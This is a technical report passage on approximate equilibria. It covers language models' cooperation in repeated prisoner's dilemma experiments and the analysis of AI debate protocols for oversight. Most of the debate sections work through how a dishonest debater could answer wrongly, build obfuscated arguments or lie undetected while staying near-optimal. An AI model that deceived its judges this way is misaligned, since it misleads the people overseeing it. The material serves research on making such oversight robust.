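On this account, students who defect one round earlier after every ten matches are adding a layer of belief each time. But the theory doesn't determine how people play in the earlier rounds, so it doesn't explain why payoffs affect cooperation there so strongly.

Asking players what they expect helps to separate tolerance from mistaken belief. *Beliefs in Repeated Games* reports an experiment that did this in each round. Most players' strategies were good replies to what they believed, but they tended to underestimate how often others used less cooperative strategies. If so, many people who cooperate too long are optimising against an imagined opponent who is more cooperative than the real one. Comparing their play with the true best reply would give a positive ε,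 even though these players weren't knowingly passing up any gain. All these theories make cooperation exactly optimal in a slightly different game, just as a small change in payoffs can turn a pure ε-equilibrium into an exact one.

### Language models told the number of rounds

Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games. Most games lasted ten rounds. The prompt gave the payoffs, the total number of rounds and the full history, and it labelled the options with neutral letters. In the basic prisoner's dilemma, each player received 3 if both cooperated and 1 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector received 5 and the cooperator received 0.

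Affonso's cooperation rates by round combine prisoner's dilemmas with related games, such as public goods games. They show three patterns:

- Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 cooperated 99–100% of the time in the first round and about 57% in the tenth.
- Gemini 3 Pro started at 86.9%, stayed above 54% through round nine and dropped to zero in round ten.
- GPT-5 Nano never cooperated more than 2.7% of the time in any round.

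Affonso suggests that the Claude models value cooperation for its own sake and that the Gemini models build a reputation, as in Kreps and colleagues' theory. Simpler explanations remain possible, because Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro played only against fixed strategies, with one trial for each combination of game and opponent. As in the 100-round dilemma, the exact best reply to grim trigger or tit-for-tat is to defect only in the last round, which here earns 32 points instead of the 30 from cooperating throughout. Gemini 3 Pro's last-round defection can therefore be explained without assuming that it tolerates small losses or builds a reputation among rational players.

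Much of the decline in Claude Opus 4.6's cooperation could be retaliation. It cooperated 92.8% of the time after an opponent had cooperated and 4.5% after a defection. At those rates, it would cooperate in 57% of tenth rounds if its opponents had cooperated in about 60% of ninth rounds, even if it treated the last round like any other. Against tit-for-tat, cooperating in round ten loses it 2 of a possible 32 points. That is near-optimal play, but the result would look the same whether or not the model took the loss into account.

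Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, looked for signs of such a calculation. Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters played a ten-round public goods game in groups of four. People contribute less as this game goes on, but the models' contributions stayed level or rose. The models contributed more when the prompt described a game with no fixed end, but they didn't defect in the last round even when the prompt pointed it out. Teo concludes that they had learned to associate open-ended games with cooperation and were not reasoning back from the end. These are small, older models, and Gemini 3 Pro's sudden drop in round ten shows that the finding doesn't hold for all language models.

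The prompt can change what a result means. In *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026), models cooperated 89–95% of the time up to the end of a 15-round dilemma. The first version of the paper compared this with backward induction, but the prompt did not state the number of rounds, so cooperation could have been part of an exact equilibrium. The second version corrects the mistake. Wording can also change how models play. Jung, Oh and colleagues (2026) found in *SODE* that some reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, tended to favour immediate gains. A short reminder to maximise the total over all rounds made several of them more willing to return cooperation.

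### Training on the game's own reward

None of these experiments trained a model on the game's payoffs. The points were only numbers in a prompt. The results therefore show how a model plays the dilemma after general training, but not how small a gain it would learn to take if its reward depended on the game. They neither support nor undermine ε-equilibrium as a description of players trained on the game.

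They do suggest where such training would start, which matters because the value of cooperating depends on how others already play. The payoffs matter too. When Embrey and colleagues simulated the students from the mild eight-round game, keeping their starting beliefs and learning rules but switching to the strong temptation, cooperation fell below 10% in fewer than 50 matches.

Evolutionary simulations resemble training by reward more closely, because strategies that earn more become more common. In *The evolution of cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma*, Nachbar (1989) found that cooperation eventually died out in such simulations, but that partial cooperation could first flourish for a long time while the population appeared to settle down. Nachbar also attributed the success of cooperation in Robert Axelrod's simulation to its limited set of strategies, which created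 cooperative equilibria that the full game lacks. Trained models could likewise cooperate because training stopped early or never tried some strategies.

A direct test would be to train models with the payoffs of a ten-round prisoner's dilemma as their reward, and track the round in which they first defect during training. If that round stopped changing while the models could still find a better reply, they would be passing up a small gain. If defection kept starting earlier, their cooperation would be a temporary phase of training.

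## What strict opposition between debaters settles and what it leaves open

Two players can cooperate in a finite prisoner's dilemma because cooperation makes both of them better off. Debate normally rules this out, because one debater wins exactly what the other loses. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) models debate as a zero-sum game in which the debaters choose their answers simultaneously. In such a game, near-optimal players must earn almost exactly what optimal players earn. Whether they must also give the same answers depends on how much reward they lose by giving a wrong one.

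### What near-optimal debaters earn

Let u be the first player's average payoff and v the game's value to that player. The second player's average payoff is then −u, and the game's value to the second player is −v. By the minimax theorem, which *Computing Strong Game-Theoretic Strategies in Jotto* (2011) states for two-player zero-sum games, the first player can guarantee an average of at least v, and the second can hold the first to at most v.

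Now suppose that the two players are in an ε-equilibrium.

1. The first player could switch to a strategy that guarantees v. Switching gains at most ε, so u ≥ v − ε.
2. The second player could switch to a strategy that holds the first to v. This also gains at most ε, so u ≤ v + ε.
3. If the first player's strategy stays the same and the second switches to the most damaging reply, the second gains at most ε. The first player still gets at least u − ε, which by step 1 is at least v − 2ε.

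The payoff is therefore within ε of the value, and the first player's strategy guarantees at least v − 2ε against any opponent. By the same argument, the second player's strategy guarantees at least −v − 2ε.

A small game shows that the guarantee can be as low as v − 2ε. The entries are the first player's payoffs:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom | −0.01 | −0.02 |

The value is 0, because Top guarantees the first player 0 and neither column lets the first player get more. If the players choose Bottom and Left, the first player gets −0.01, and each player could gain 0.01 by switching alone. Bottom guarantees the first player only −0.02, which is 0.02 short of the value. The two players' guarantees can't both fall this far short, because the shortfalls add up to the sum of what the players could gain by switching alone, which is 0.02 here. This sum is called the duality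 gap, and *A Direct Second-Order Method for Solving Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (2025) notes that it is at most 2ε in any ε-equilibrium.

Step 1 doesn't depend on the game being zero-sum. *Absorbing Blackwell Games* (2022) states it for a class of games with any number of players, where each player in an ε-equilibrium gets at least their minmax value minus ε. The minmax value is the lowest payoff that the others can hold a player to. In the repeated dilemma it is 0 per round, so a cooperative payoff of 2 easily satisfies this bound. A zero-sum game adds step 2, because a lower limit on one player's payoff is then an upper limit on the other's.

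Strict opposition between debaters rules out a cartel of the kind Radner studied, whose members all earn more than they would under competition. Two debaters cannot both earn more than their values, and neither can earn more than ε above their own value.

### Repeating the debate a known number of times

Suppose the same two players play a zero-sum game T times, and both know T. The first player can average at least v by using the strategy that guarantees v in every round, whatever has happened before. The second player can likewise keep that average at or below v. The repeated game therefore has the same value per round as the single game, and the three steps apply to average payoffs. The average payoff in an ε-equilibrium stays within ε of v however many rounds are played, whereas in the dilemma a single extra round could make full cooperation possible.

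Single rounds are less tightly constrained. Suppose two players play matching pennies 100 times, scoring 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. Subtracting a half from every payoff makes the game zero-sum. They agree that the first player wins the odd rounds and the second wins the even ones, and that if either breaks the pattern, both toss fair coins from then on. The first player could win round 100 instead of losing it as agreed, gaining 1 in total, or 0.01 per round. No other deviation gains more. Taking turns is therefore an ε-equilibrium when ε is 1/T, the same threshold as for cooperation in the dilemma, whereas in an exact equilibrium both players toss fair coins in every round.

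Two debaters could take turns letting each other's false answers pass in the same way, but they would have little reason to start or continue. Each averages 0.5 per round with or without the agreement, so the threat of ending it would not deter either from breaking it. The first player gains 1 by breaking the pattern in any of the fifty rounds they are due to lose. In the dilemma, by contrast, a player gains by defecting only in the last round.

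Taking turns also requires the debaters to remember earlier debates. Irving and colleagues argued that such memory doesn't change optimal play, because a strategy that treats each debate separately does at least as well. Near-optimal play is less restricted, so it is safer to start each debate without a record of the previous ones.

### Equal payoffs, different answers

In a zero-sum game, each player gets the same payoff in every exact equilibrium. *The discrete yet ubiquitous theorems of Carathéodory, Helly, Sperner, Tucker, and Tverberg* (2017) points out that this fails in broader classes of two-player games. Even in a zero-sum game, equilibria with the same payoffs can contain different answers, and those answers can all be wrong.

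Kovařík and Carey show this with a simplified game called feature debate. The question has a numerical answer between 0 and 1, and each debater states a number. They then take turns revealing a limited number of true facts, and the judge estimates the answer from those facts. A debater's payoff is how far the opponent's number is from the judge's estimate minus how far the debater's own number is from it. The debater who goes first is chosen at random.

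The second speaker can have an advantage, so the judge's estimate may depend on who opens. Kovařík and Carey prove that the optimal answers are all the numbers between the judge's estimate when the debater arguing for the higher number opens and the judge's estimate when the other debater opens. Suppose these estimates are 0.4 and 0.6. If one debater answers 0.58 and the other 0.42, the debater who answered 0.58 loses 0.16 when opening and gains 0.16 when replying, so both average zero. They would also average zero if both answered 0.5.

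The correct answer may lie outside this range. Suppose the debaters are asked what share of four claims is true, and three of the claims are true. The judge initially considers each claim equally likely to be true or false, and each debater can reveal the truth about only one. The debater arguing for the higher number reveals a true claim and the other reveals the false one, so the judge's estimate is 0.5. The only optimal answer is 0.5, although the correct one is 0.75. A debater who gave the correct answer would lose 0.25 to an opponent who answered 0.5.

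Sornwanee (2026), in *Rational Alignments of Superintelligences via Debates*, reaches a similar conclusion with debaters who are almost strictly opposed. Each mainly wants the human to choose its answer, but also cares slightly whether the human is right. Evidence for the true answer may be a little more or a little less persuasive than evidence for the false one. With two debaters, two possible answers and enough rounds of argument, both debaters give whichever answer is easier to argue for, true or false, even if they would slightly prefer the human to believe the other one. A debater who chose the harder answer would lose, while two who choose the easier answer each have an even chance of being selected.

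### The reward gap

Opposition therefore has to be combined with an assumption about how much reward debaters lose by answering wrongly. A debater's policy is its way of answering and arguing, and p is the fraction of questions that a debater using that policy answers wrongly. Suppose that for every policy, some available opponent can hold the debater's average payoff to at most v − g·p. The reward gap, g, is the average reward that the debater loses for each wrong answer when it faces that opponent. In the example with four claims, there is no positive g because the wrong answer is optimal.

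In an ε-equilibrium, the debater's policy guarantees at least v − 2ε against every available opponent, including the one that holds it to v − g·p. So v − 2ε ≤ v − g·p, which gives

p ≤ 2ε/g.

The table shows the resulting limit when ε is 0.01 and how small ε must be to keep wrong answers to one in a hundred.

| Reward gap g | Most wrong answers at ε = 0.01 | ε needed for at most 1% wrong |
|---|---|---|
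| 0.5 | 4% | 0.0025 |
| 0.1 | 20% | 0.0005 |
| 0.02 | no limit | 0.0001 |
| 0.01 | no limit | 0.00005 |

When g is 0.5, a debater really can be wrong on 4% of questions. Suppose that the opponent exposes half of the wrong answers, that each exposure lowers the debater's payoff by 0.5, and that an unexposed wrong answer earns as much as a correct one. The debater loses 0.04 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.01 on average by answering wrongly, and the opponent forgoes another 0.01 by missing the other half, so the 4% uses up both players' tolerance of 0.01. If the opponent exposed every wrong answer, the debater could be wrong on only 2% of questions before it had more than 0.01 to gain from honesty.

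These limits apply to averages over all questions. If both debaters were within 0.01 of their best reply on every question, and the gap of 0.5 also held on every question, a debater could answer any given question wrongly at most 4% of the time. A debater that always gives the same answer to a question could then never get it wrong. But training that rewards average performance does not guarantee this for rare questions.

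When g is 0.01, the formula gives a limit of 200%, which excludes nothing. Even a debater that is wrong on every question can then be in an ε-equilibrium with an opponent that exposes the wrong answers as well as anyone could, because the debater loses only 0.01 by giving them, which is within the tolerance. The limit excludes nothing whenever g is at most 2ε. Multiplying all the rewards by 100 helps only if the training error doesn't grow in proportion, because the limit depends on the ratio of ε to g.

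This is the zero-sum counterpart of full cooperation in the 100-round dilemma, which becomes possible at the same ε. The debater can be wrong on every question, though it would always be right in any exact equilibrium. In both cases the behaviour is as far as possible from exact equilibrium, but it is still an approximate equilibrium because no player can gain more than 0.01 by changing it.

Unlike the debaters, cooperators in the dilemma both gain from the arrangement, so each has good reason to keep it going until the last round. The dishonest debater earns 0.01 less than an honest one, and its opponent gains that 0.01, so the game gives a debater no incentive to start lying or to continue. The lying would need another cause, such as a habit from earlier training or an aim that the debater values at more than 0.01. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) makes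 the related point that a debater with a hidden aim can choose among many near-optimal strategies, and that these can differ in their other effects even when the verdict is correct.

The route back to exact equilibrium also differs. In the dilemma, cooperation unravels only from the last round backwards, whereas the debater can improve on any question at any time. Correcting half of its answers gains it 0.005, and correcting all of them gains it 0.01. The designer of a debate can also try to increase g by changing the rules or the judge.

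### Opponents that training can produce

One objection is that an ideal opponent might expose every lie while no opponent that anyone can train does. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives an example. A debater claims that a large number is prime, although it is the product of two large primes. It divides the possible factors into intervals and claims that none of them contains a factor. When the opponent picks an interval, the debater divides that one further. Both can run a quick test showing that the number isn't prime, so both know that one of the claims is false, but nobody knows an efficient way to find out which.

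Suppose the number has 600 digits, and the debater divides the range up to its square root into ten parts, then divides the chosen part into ten, and so on until a single possible factor is left, which takes about 300 steps. An ideal opponent picks the right part every time, so the debater loses the whole stake by lying. An opponent that guesses reaches the factor with a probability of about 10⁻³⁰⁰. If the opponent can do no better than guess, g is also about 10⁻³⁰⁰ of the stake, and no ε that training could achieve would make the limit on wrong answers useful.

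The objection is correct, but the derivation can take it into account. The opponent that defines g must be one that training can reach, and so must the honest policy that the debater could switch to. Suppose the best honest policy within reach guarantees only v − h, perhaps because the debater can't always prove what it knows. If neither side can gain more than ε by switching to anything within reach, the limit becomes

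p ≤ (2ε + h)/g.

With ε at 0.01, g at 0.5 and h at 0.05, up to 14% of answers can be wrong, compared with 4% when h is zero. A weak opponent can raise this limit further. If h is zero but trainable opponents expose only a tenth of the wrong answers that an ideal one would, g falls from 0.5 to 0.05 and the limit rises from 4% to 40%. If they expose only one in twenty-five, g is 0.02 and there is no limit.

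Proving that a good enough opponent exists is easier than showing that training will find it. For their own protocol, Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that every fixed debater has a sufficiently strong opponent that needs only moderately more computation than the debater. Their proof builds this opponent through a series of corrections, but they acknowledge that nobody can run the procedure, because each correction uses the true answers, which would take exponential computation to obtain. The proof therefore shows that the opponent need not be impossibly large, but it doesn't show that training would find it.

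The objection is weaker if someone can write down the opponent's strategy in advance. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives a rule for choosing which part of an argument to challenge. The rule has a known minimum chance of catching a lie, whatever strategy the liar uses. Li and colleagues expect such a fixed strategy to be easier to train than one that must adapt to each liar.

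In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) study the learning process itself, over a long series of debates in which one debater proposes answers and the other tries to refute them. They prove that the number of wrong answers is at most the sum of the two debaters' regrets. The proposer's regret is the number of debates it loses. The refuter's regret is the number it loses minus the number in which the proposer was right and had an argument that no reply could defeat. The bound therefore depends on both debaters' shortfalls, as the formula for p does.

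The paper's main example shows what happens when only the proposer does well. The same yes-or-no question comes up in every debate, and the proposer gives an answer together with one of two pieces of evidence. If the proposer gives the right piece, the judge reaches the correct answer whatever the refuter does. Otherwise the judge accepts whatever the refuter claims. The proposer keeps the same answer and evidence until it loses, then tries another combination at random.

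If the refuter always contradicts the proposer, the proposer loses 1.5 debates on average before it settles on the truth. If the refuter always agrees, a proposer that starts with the wrong answer and the wrong evidence never loses and never changes. On average, at least a quarter of all answers are then wrong, even though the proposer loses no more than 1.5 debates in expectation. This isn't an ε-equilibrium for small ε, because the refuter could have won every debate in which it agreed with a wrong answer. But someone who looked only at the proposer's results would think training had gone almost perfectly.

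*AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) gives some evidence about how current language models compare with these assumptions. It reports that models persuaded judges more often when defending positions they already held, which suggests that honesty has an advantage. But when judges compared arguments in pairs, they tended to rate those that went against the model's beliefs as better. The questions were also subjective, so the experiment measured sincerity rather than correctness.

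*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) shows that the opponent can matter a great deal. In 14 of the 20 combinations of models and formats tested, at least 70% of the judge's errors came from endorsing wrong answers, and a judge who heard only one side tended to accept a plausible story. If trained opponents often fail to object, a debater will lose much less reward for wrong answers than it would against a capable critic. Neither paper measures g. To estimate it, researchers could fix a debater that gives a known share of wrong answers, train new opponents against it, and record how much reward the fixed debater loses. The measured loss would be a minimum for that debater, since training might have missed a better opponent.

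## What the theorems for debate protocols require of near-optimal players

Using the bound p ≤ 2ε/g requires knowing the reward gap g, which depends on the rules of the debate. Theorists have published several sets of rules with proofs that honesty wins. Most of these proofs assume that the players optimise exactly, but they also show how much a liar loses, which gives a value for g. Only Theorem 6.2 of Brown-Cohen and colleagues, on prover-estimator debate, states directly how far from optimal the players may be.

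In this report, ε means the permitted gain, except in Theorem 6.2, where α is the permitted gain and ε is an error parameter that determines how many questions the prover may get wrong. Kovařík and Carey use ε for the error in an answer, and they judge their debates by exactly optimal play.

### Recursive debate and hidden flaws

Irving and colleagues illustrate their recursive protocol by counting the primes below a large number x. The first debater states how many there are below x and how many below x/2. If the total is false, the count for at least one half must be false, and the opponent names that half. The first debater then splits that half in the same way, and they repeat this until a single number is left, which the judge tests. With about a million numbers, this takes 20 rounds.

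With optimal play and a judge of modest computing power, debate can provably settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with limited memory, though perhaps only in an enormous amount of time. The theorem assumes debaters with unlimited computing power and includes no tolerance for near-optimal play.

If one half is false in each round of the prime-counting example, an opponent that names the false half 99% of the time still exposes a false total in 82% of debates, so occasional slips do little harm. An opponent that doesn't know where the lie is and can only guess succeeds in about one debate in a million, which removes almost the whole reward gap.

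Barnes and Christiano report in *Debate update* that this second case came up often when people debated physics questions. A dishonest debater could build an argument with a fatal error that neither side could locate. The debater picks a subclaim that is probably true if their answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if their answer is wrong. They assert it in support of the answer, then repeat the process with new subclaims. After many repetitions, they have probably asserted enough false subclaims to support a false answer, without knowing which ones are false.

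Barnes and Christiano call these obfuscated arguments. One example comes from the earlier debater who claims that a product of two large primes is prime. When the opponent cites the quick test that shows otherwise, this debater can reply that the proof behind the test must contain an error somewhere. The judge then sees two long arguments, and almost any step the judge checks in either one will be correct.

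They conclude that a judge can trust an argument only if random checks would find its flaws. This requires the argument to be either small, or robust enough that it stays correct unless many of its steps are wrong. The later protocols quantify this robustness.

### Writing out the whole argument

One solution is to have the first debater write out every step that leads to the answer, as in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023). The opponent names a step it believes is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. An honest opponent can find a mistake by carrying out the same steps itself. The protocol is "doubly efficient" because honest debaters need only a moderate amount of computation and the judge needs much less.

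If human judgements are consistent, the honest side always wins, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. If the judgements vary, the first debater states for each step how likely a human is to say yes, and both debaters then contribute to a random number that settles the step. The opponent can stop the debate at any step and have the judge poll human raters to check the stated probability. The first debater wins at least 3/5 of the time if it is honest and its answer is right, and at most 2/5 of the time if it is dishonest and its answer is wrong.

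This version needs a limit, K, on how sensitive the final answer is to human opinion. If every probability that a human says yes changes by at most some amount, the probability of the final answer can change by at most K times that amount. The number of ratings the judge needs depends on K but not on the length of the argument. When K is 1, the protocol's formula still gives about 20 million ratings.

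The 2023 paper doesn't discuss near-optimal play, but its guarantees hold on every question and against every opponent, so they imply a reward gap. The gap is 1 when judgements are consistent and at least 1/5 when they vary. With an ε of 0.01, near-optimal debaters can be wrong on at most 2% of questions in the first case and 10% in the second.

To get this tolerance, the protocol requires longer arguments. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* notes that the version of a computation that humans can judge may be far too long for an AI system to write out, even when the system's own version is short. Suppose a debater splits a claim into 12 subclaims, then splits each of those into 12 more, and so on for five levels. Doubly-efficient debate requires the debater to write out all 248,832 claims at the fifth level, whereas recursive debate follows a single path of five splits.

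### Prover-estimator debate

Prover-estimator debate follows a single path without requiring the opponent to find the lie. The prover answers the question and defends the answer. Its opponent, the estimator, only states how likely each claim is to be true, and the prover must show where these probabilities are wrong.

A debate of depth d runs as follows. The reward ratio r is 1/ρ, where ρ is the stability parameter.

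1. The prover answers yes or no. The estimator gives a probability that the correct answer is yes, and a random draw with that probability produces a yes or a no. If the draw matches the prover's answer, the prover earns rᵈ⁺¹.
2. Round k begins, with k counting down from d to 1. The prover says whether the estimator's probability for the current claim is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into subclaims.
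3. The estimator gives probabilities for the subclaims, and a random draw marks each one true or false. A rule that everyone accepted in advance combines these results into a verdict on the current claim, which counts as 1 for true and 0 for false.
4. The prover's reward is rᵏ times the difference between the verdict and the estimator's earlier probability. It is positive if the prover named the right direction, negative if it named the wrong one, and zero if it said "about right".
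5. The prover chooses one subclaim as the next current claim.
6. After the last round, a human judges the remaining subclaim. The prover gains or loses the full difference between this judgement and the estimator's probability.

The estimator loses whatever the prover gains. When ρ is 4 and d is 5, the opening reward is 1/4,096. The stakes are 1/1,024 in the first round and quadruple at each step, reaching 1 when the human judges.

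Suppose the estimator's probability for each subclaim is off by at most e. The argument is ρ-stable if the combined verdict is then wrong with probability at most ρe, even if errors in different subclaims tend to occur together. For example, suppose a claim is true if more than half of 12 studies support it, and 8 do. The estimator would have to mark at least 2 of those 8 wrongly to overturn the verdict. The average number of wrong marks among the 8 is at most 8e, so the probability of 2 or more is at most 4e, and ρ is 4. If the claim needed the support of all 12 studies, one wrong mark would overturn the verdict and ρ would be 12.

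If the estimator gives a true claim a probability of 0, an honest prover misses the opening reward and says "too low". If the estimator is accurate about the subclaims, the verdict is "true" and the prover earns 1/1,024. To make the verdict "false" instead, the estimator has to be wrong by at least 1/4 about some subclaim. The prover then chooses that subclaim, and the estimator faces the same loss again, because each round shrinks its error by at most a factor of four and raises the stakes by a factor of four. When the human judges, the estimator can no longer avoid the loss.

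An estimator that starts with this lie therefore gives the prover at least 1/1,024 on average, while an accurate estimator gives it 1/4,096. The estimator does best by being accurate, and an honest prover is guaranteed an average of 1/ρᵈ⁺¹, or about 0.00024. This completeness result requires the prover to know the correct answer to every subclaim and to have a ρ-stable argument.

The soundness result is about provers that lie. Suppose one of ten subclaims is false and neither player knows which. The estimator gives each a 90% probability of being true. If the prover picks one and says its estimate is too low, the estimate is off by 0.1 in the prover's favour nine times in ten and by 0.9 against the prover one time in ten. These errors average out to zero, so the estimator keeps the obfuscated argument from working without having to find the false subclaim.

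In general, Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that for every fixed prover there is an estimator that holds its average payoff to at most

(share of questions answered correctly)/ρᵈ⁺¹ + η,

where η is a positive number that shrinks as the estimator gets more computation. This holds even if the prover's argument is unstable. A prover that has only a fragile argument for the truth may therefore fail to earn the honest payoff, but it can't use a fragile argument to profit from a lie.

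The estimator may need a lot of computation. The proof's upper bound on that computation grows with 1/η² and contains the factor 2³𐞥, where q is the number of subclaims in each round. For 12 subclaims, that factor is about 69 billion. An estimator that needs less computation may exist, but the theorem guarantees a practical one only when each claim has few subclaims.

### What Theorem 6.2 requires

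The theorem uses a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which the prover commits to a strategy first and the estimator replies. In an α-approximate version, the estimator's reply to any prover strategy gives it a payoff within α of its best reply's, and the prover's strategy gives it a payoff within α of the best it could achieve, given how the estimator would reply.

Theorem 6.2 requires that α be below ε/ρᵈ⁺¹ and that the prover have solvable, ρ-stable arguments for almost all questions. Under these conditions, the prover answers more than a fraction 1 − 5ε of the questions correctly in every such equilibrium. For example, if ρ = 4, d = 5 and ε = 0.01, α must be below about 0.0000024, and the prover then answers more than 95% of the questions correctly.

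The proof compares a partly dishonest prover's payoff with the payoff it could get by being honest. Here G = 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ is the honest payoff, and p is the share of questions the prover gets wrong.

1. By soundness, some available estimator holds this prover to at most (1 − p)G + η. The proof sets η to εG.
2. The actual estimator is within α of its best reply, so the prover earns at most (1 − p)G + εG + α.
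3. By completeness, an honest prover would earn at least G − 2εG against any estimator. The 2εG allows for questions on which it lacks a suitable argument.
4. The actual prover is within α of its best option, so it earns at least G − 2εG − α.

These steps give p ≤ 3ε + 2α/G, which is below 5ε if α is below εG. This is the earlier bound (2ε + h)/g, with α as the permitted gain, G as the reward gap and 3εG as the honest shortfall h. The same steps work for an ordinary ε-equilibrium if the prover uses one fixed strategy, because the honest payoff in step 3 is guaranteed against every estimator.

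With these numbers, the limit on wrong answers is 3% when α is zero and about 11% when α is 0.00001. By the time α reaches 0.00012, the limit exceeds 100% and so rules nothing out. The theorem's condition is only sufficient, so players who don't meet it may still be honest. Honest play against an accurate estimator remains an approximate equilibrium no matter how large α is.

But players who miss the condition by enough may also be completely dishonest. Suppose the estimator always reports the correct answers, while the prover answers every question wrongly and then says "about right" in every round. The prover earns nothing, and would earn 1/4,096 by being honest. The estimator can't do better by changing its reports, because a prover that never names a direction can't lose anything. When α is 0.00025, neither player can gain more than α by changing strategy, so the two are in an approximate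 equilibrium.

The required accuracy depends heavily on the structure of the argument. The table shows the limits for ε at 0.01.

| Stability parameter ρ | Depth d | Honest prover's guaranteed payoff | α must be below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 0.016 | 0.00016 |
| 4 | 5 | 0.00024 | 0.0000024 |
| 4 | 10 | 0.00000024 | 0.0000000024 |
| 12 | 5 | 0.00000033 | 0.0000000033 |

In the repeated prisoner's dilemma with pure strategies, ε had to shrink in proportion to 1/T to exclude cooperation. Here α has to shrink exponentially with the depth, so going from 5 levels to 10 makes its upper limit about a thousand times smaller.

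The allowance for unsuitable questions is just as small. On average, the honest prover may lose at most 2εG to them, or about 0.0000049. It can lose about 1 in a single debate, so if it lost that much on every unsuitable question, only about one question in 200,000 could be unsuitable. A prover that recognises these questions can lose less by saying "about right".

The small payoffs also make training hard to monitor. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest using the prover's average payoff to tell whether training has succeeded, since a prover that frequently lies can't average 0.00024 against a good estimator. But if the payoff's standard deviation across debates were 0.1, it would take about 1.7 billion debates to measure the average to within 0.0000024.

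### The correction of July 2026

These figures come from the corrected version of the paper, which replaced the stability condition in the first version (June 2025) and the theorems that relied on it. The original condition required ρ to be below 1, so that small errors in the subclaims produced even smaller errors in the conclusion. It limited the estimator's error on each subclaim after every possible sequence of earlier results. This excluded estimators that are nearly right about each subclaim on average but make all their mistakes on the same rare occasions. The corrected condition includes these estimators because it limits only the average error on each subclaim. Under this condition, ρ can't be below 1 if the conclusion depends on the subclaims at all, because errors that always occur together carry over to the conclusion in full.

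In the first version, the prover was supposed to be correct on more than a 1 − 4ε fraction of questions if α was below ε/2n, where n is the length of the question in bits. The corrected limit on α depends on ρ and d instead, and is stricter for fragile or deep arguments.

The original condition excluded any argument in which errors can accumulate, such as a proof that needs every one of its steps. Barnes had objected to the condition in the discussion below *Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen and Irving's (2025) summary of the first version. The corrected theorem covers such arguments, but it leaves little tolerance when an argument has 12 necessary steps at each level, as the last row of the table shows.

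Barnes also argued that the protocol doesn't solve the original examples of obfuscated arguments. The difficulty in those examples was telling certain honest arguments from dishonest ones, and a judge could always have rejected both to avoid being fooled. This objection still applies, because completeness doesn't guarantee that a prover who knows the truth but has only a fragile argument for it will be rewarded for telling the truth.

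In the same discussion, Irving stressed that both players must have similar knowledge and ability, as two copies of one model would. If the prover is a much stronger model, it may steer the argument in ways the estimator cannot defend against.

### Honesty as the best policy on each question

Li and colleagues published a simpler protocol in 2026 for the same kinds of argument. In each round, the prover splits the current claim into subclaims and states which are true. The opponent calculates ρ from these answers. If ρ is above an agreed limit, the prover loses at once for relying on too fragile an argument. Otherwise the opponent picks one subclaim at random, with probabilities from the same calculation, and the debate continues on that subclaim. After d rounds, a human judges the last subclaim, and the prover wins if its stated answer matches the judgement.

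Their main example is a majority vote. Suppose the prover says that 8 of the 12 studies from before support the claim, and the opponent picks one of those 8 at random. If the claim is false, at least 2 of the 8 statements must be false, so the opponent has at least a 1/4 chance of picking a false one. If the prover had said that only 7 studies support it, one false statement would be enough to overturn the majority. Then ρ would be 7, and the prover would lose immediately if the limit was 4.

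Li and colleagues prove that, whatever rule combines the subclaims, a suitable choice of probabilities gives the opponent at least a 1/ρ chance of picking a false subclaim in each round. The opponent therefore exposes a false answer over d rounds with probability at least 1/ρᵈ, which is 1/1,024 when ρ is 4 and d is 5.

This result is stronger than Theorem 6.2 because it applies to each question separately, whereas the estimator's guarantee is an average over questions. The opponent also uses the same strategy against every prover. A prover that knows the answers and has a stable argument always wins by being honest, so no other strategy can do better. Li and colleagues describe honesty as a dominant strategy for both debaters, meaning that it is best whatever the other does. For the opponent, this holds only approximately, and only once the debate has been repeated enough times. In a single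 run, an opponent that knew where the lies were could guarantee a win by going straight to them.

Dominance establishes which strategy is best, but near-optimal players' choices also depend on how much better it is. In a single run, that margin can be tiny. Suppose the prover lies about every question. Whenever it has to defend a false claim, it says that 8 of 12 subclaims are true when only 6 are, since 2 false statements are the minimum it needs. It defends true subclaims honestly and false ones by repeating this method. An opponent that chooses among the 8 at random will pick a false one a quarter of the time, so the chance that it does so in all five rounds is 1/1,024.

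If a win is worth 1 and a loss 0, this prover earns 1,023/1,024 by always lying and 1 by always being honest. The difference is about 0.00098, so the lying prover is within 0.001 of its best reply even though every answer is wrong. This outcome is consistent with Theorem 4.2 in the same paper, which guarantees detection only with probability at least 1/ρᵈ.

For this to be an ε-equilibrium at 0.001, the opponent's payoff must also be within 0.001 of what its best reply would earn. An opponent that could locate the lies would win every debate instead of one in 1,024, gaining almost 1 over choosing at random. Even if it could expose only one lie in a hundred, it would gain about 0.009, nine times the tolerance. The dishonest equilibrium therefore exists only if the opponent cannot find the lies much more often than it would by chance, or if the rules force it to choose at random.

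Even partial knowledge helps the opponent a great deal. If it can recognise enough suspicious subclaims to pick a false one half the time instead of a quarter, it exposes the prover in 1 in 32 debates. The prover then loses about 0.03 by lying, so the arrangement is no longer a 0.001-approximate equilibrium.

### What it costs to restore the reward gap

The obvious remedy is to run the debate many times on the same question and let the prover win only if it wins every run. If each run independently exposes a lie with probability 1/1,024, the chance that none of N runs exposes it is (1 − 1/1,024)ᴺ, which falls to 1% after about 4,700 runs. An honest prover that wins every run still gets the same reward, so the reward gap rises from about 0.001 to 0.99.

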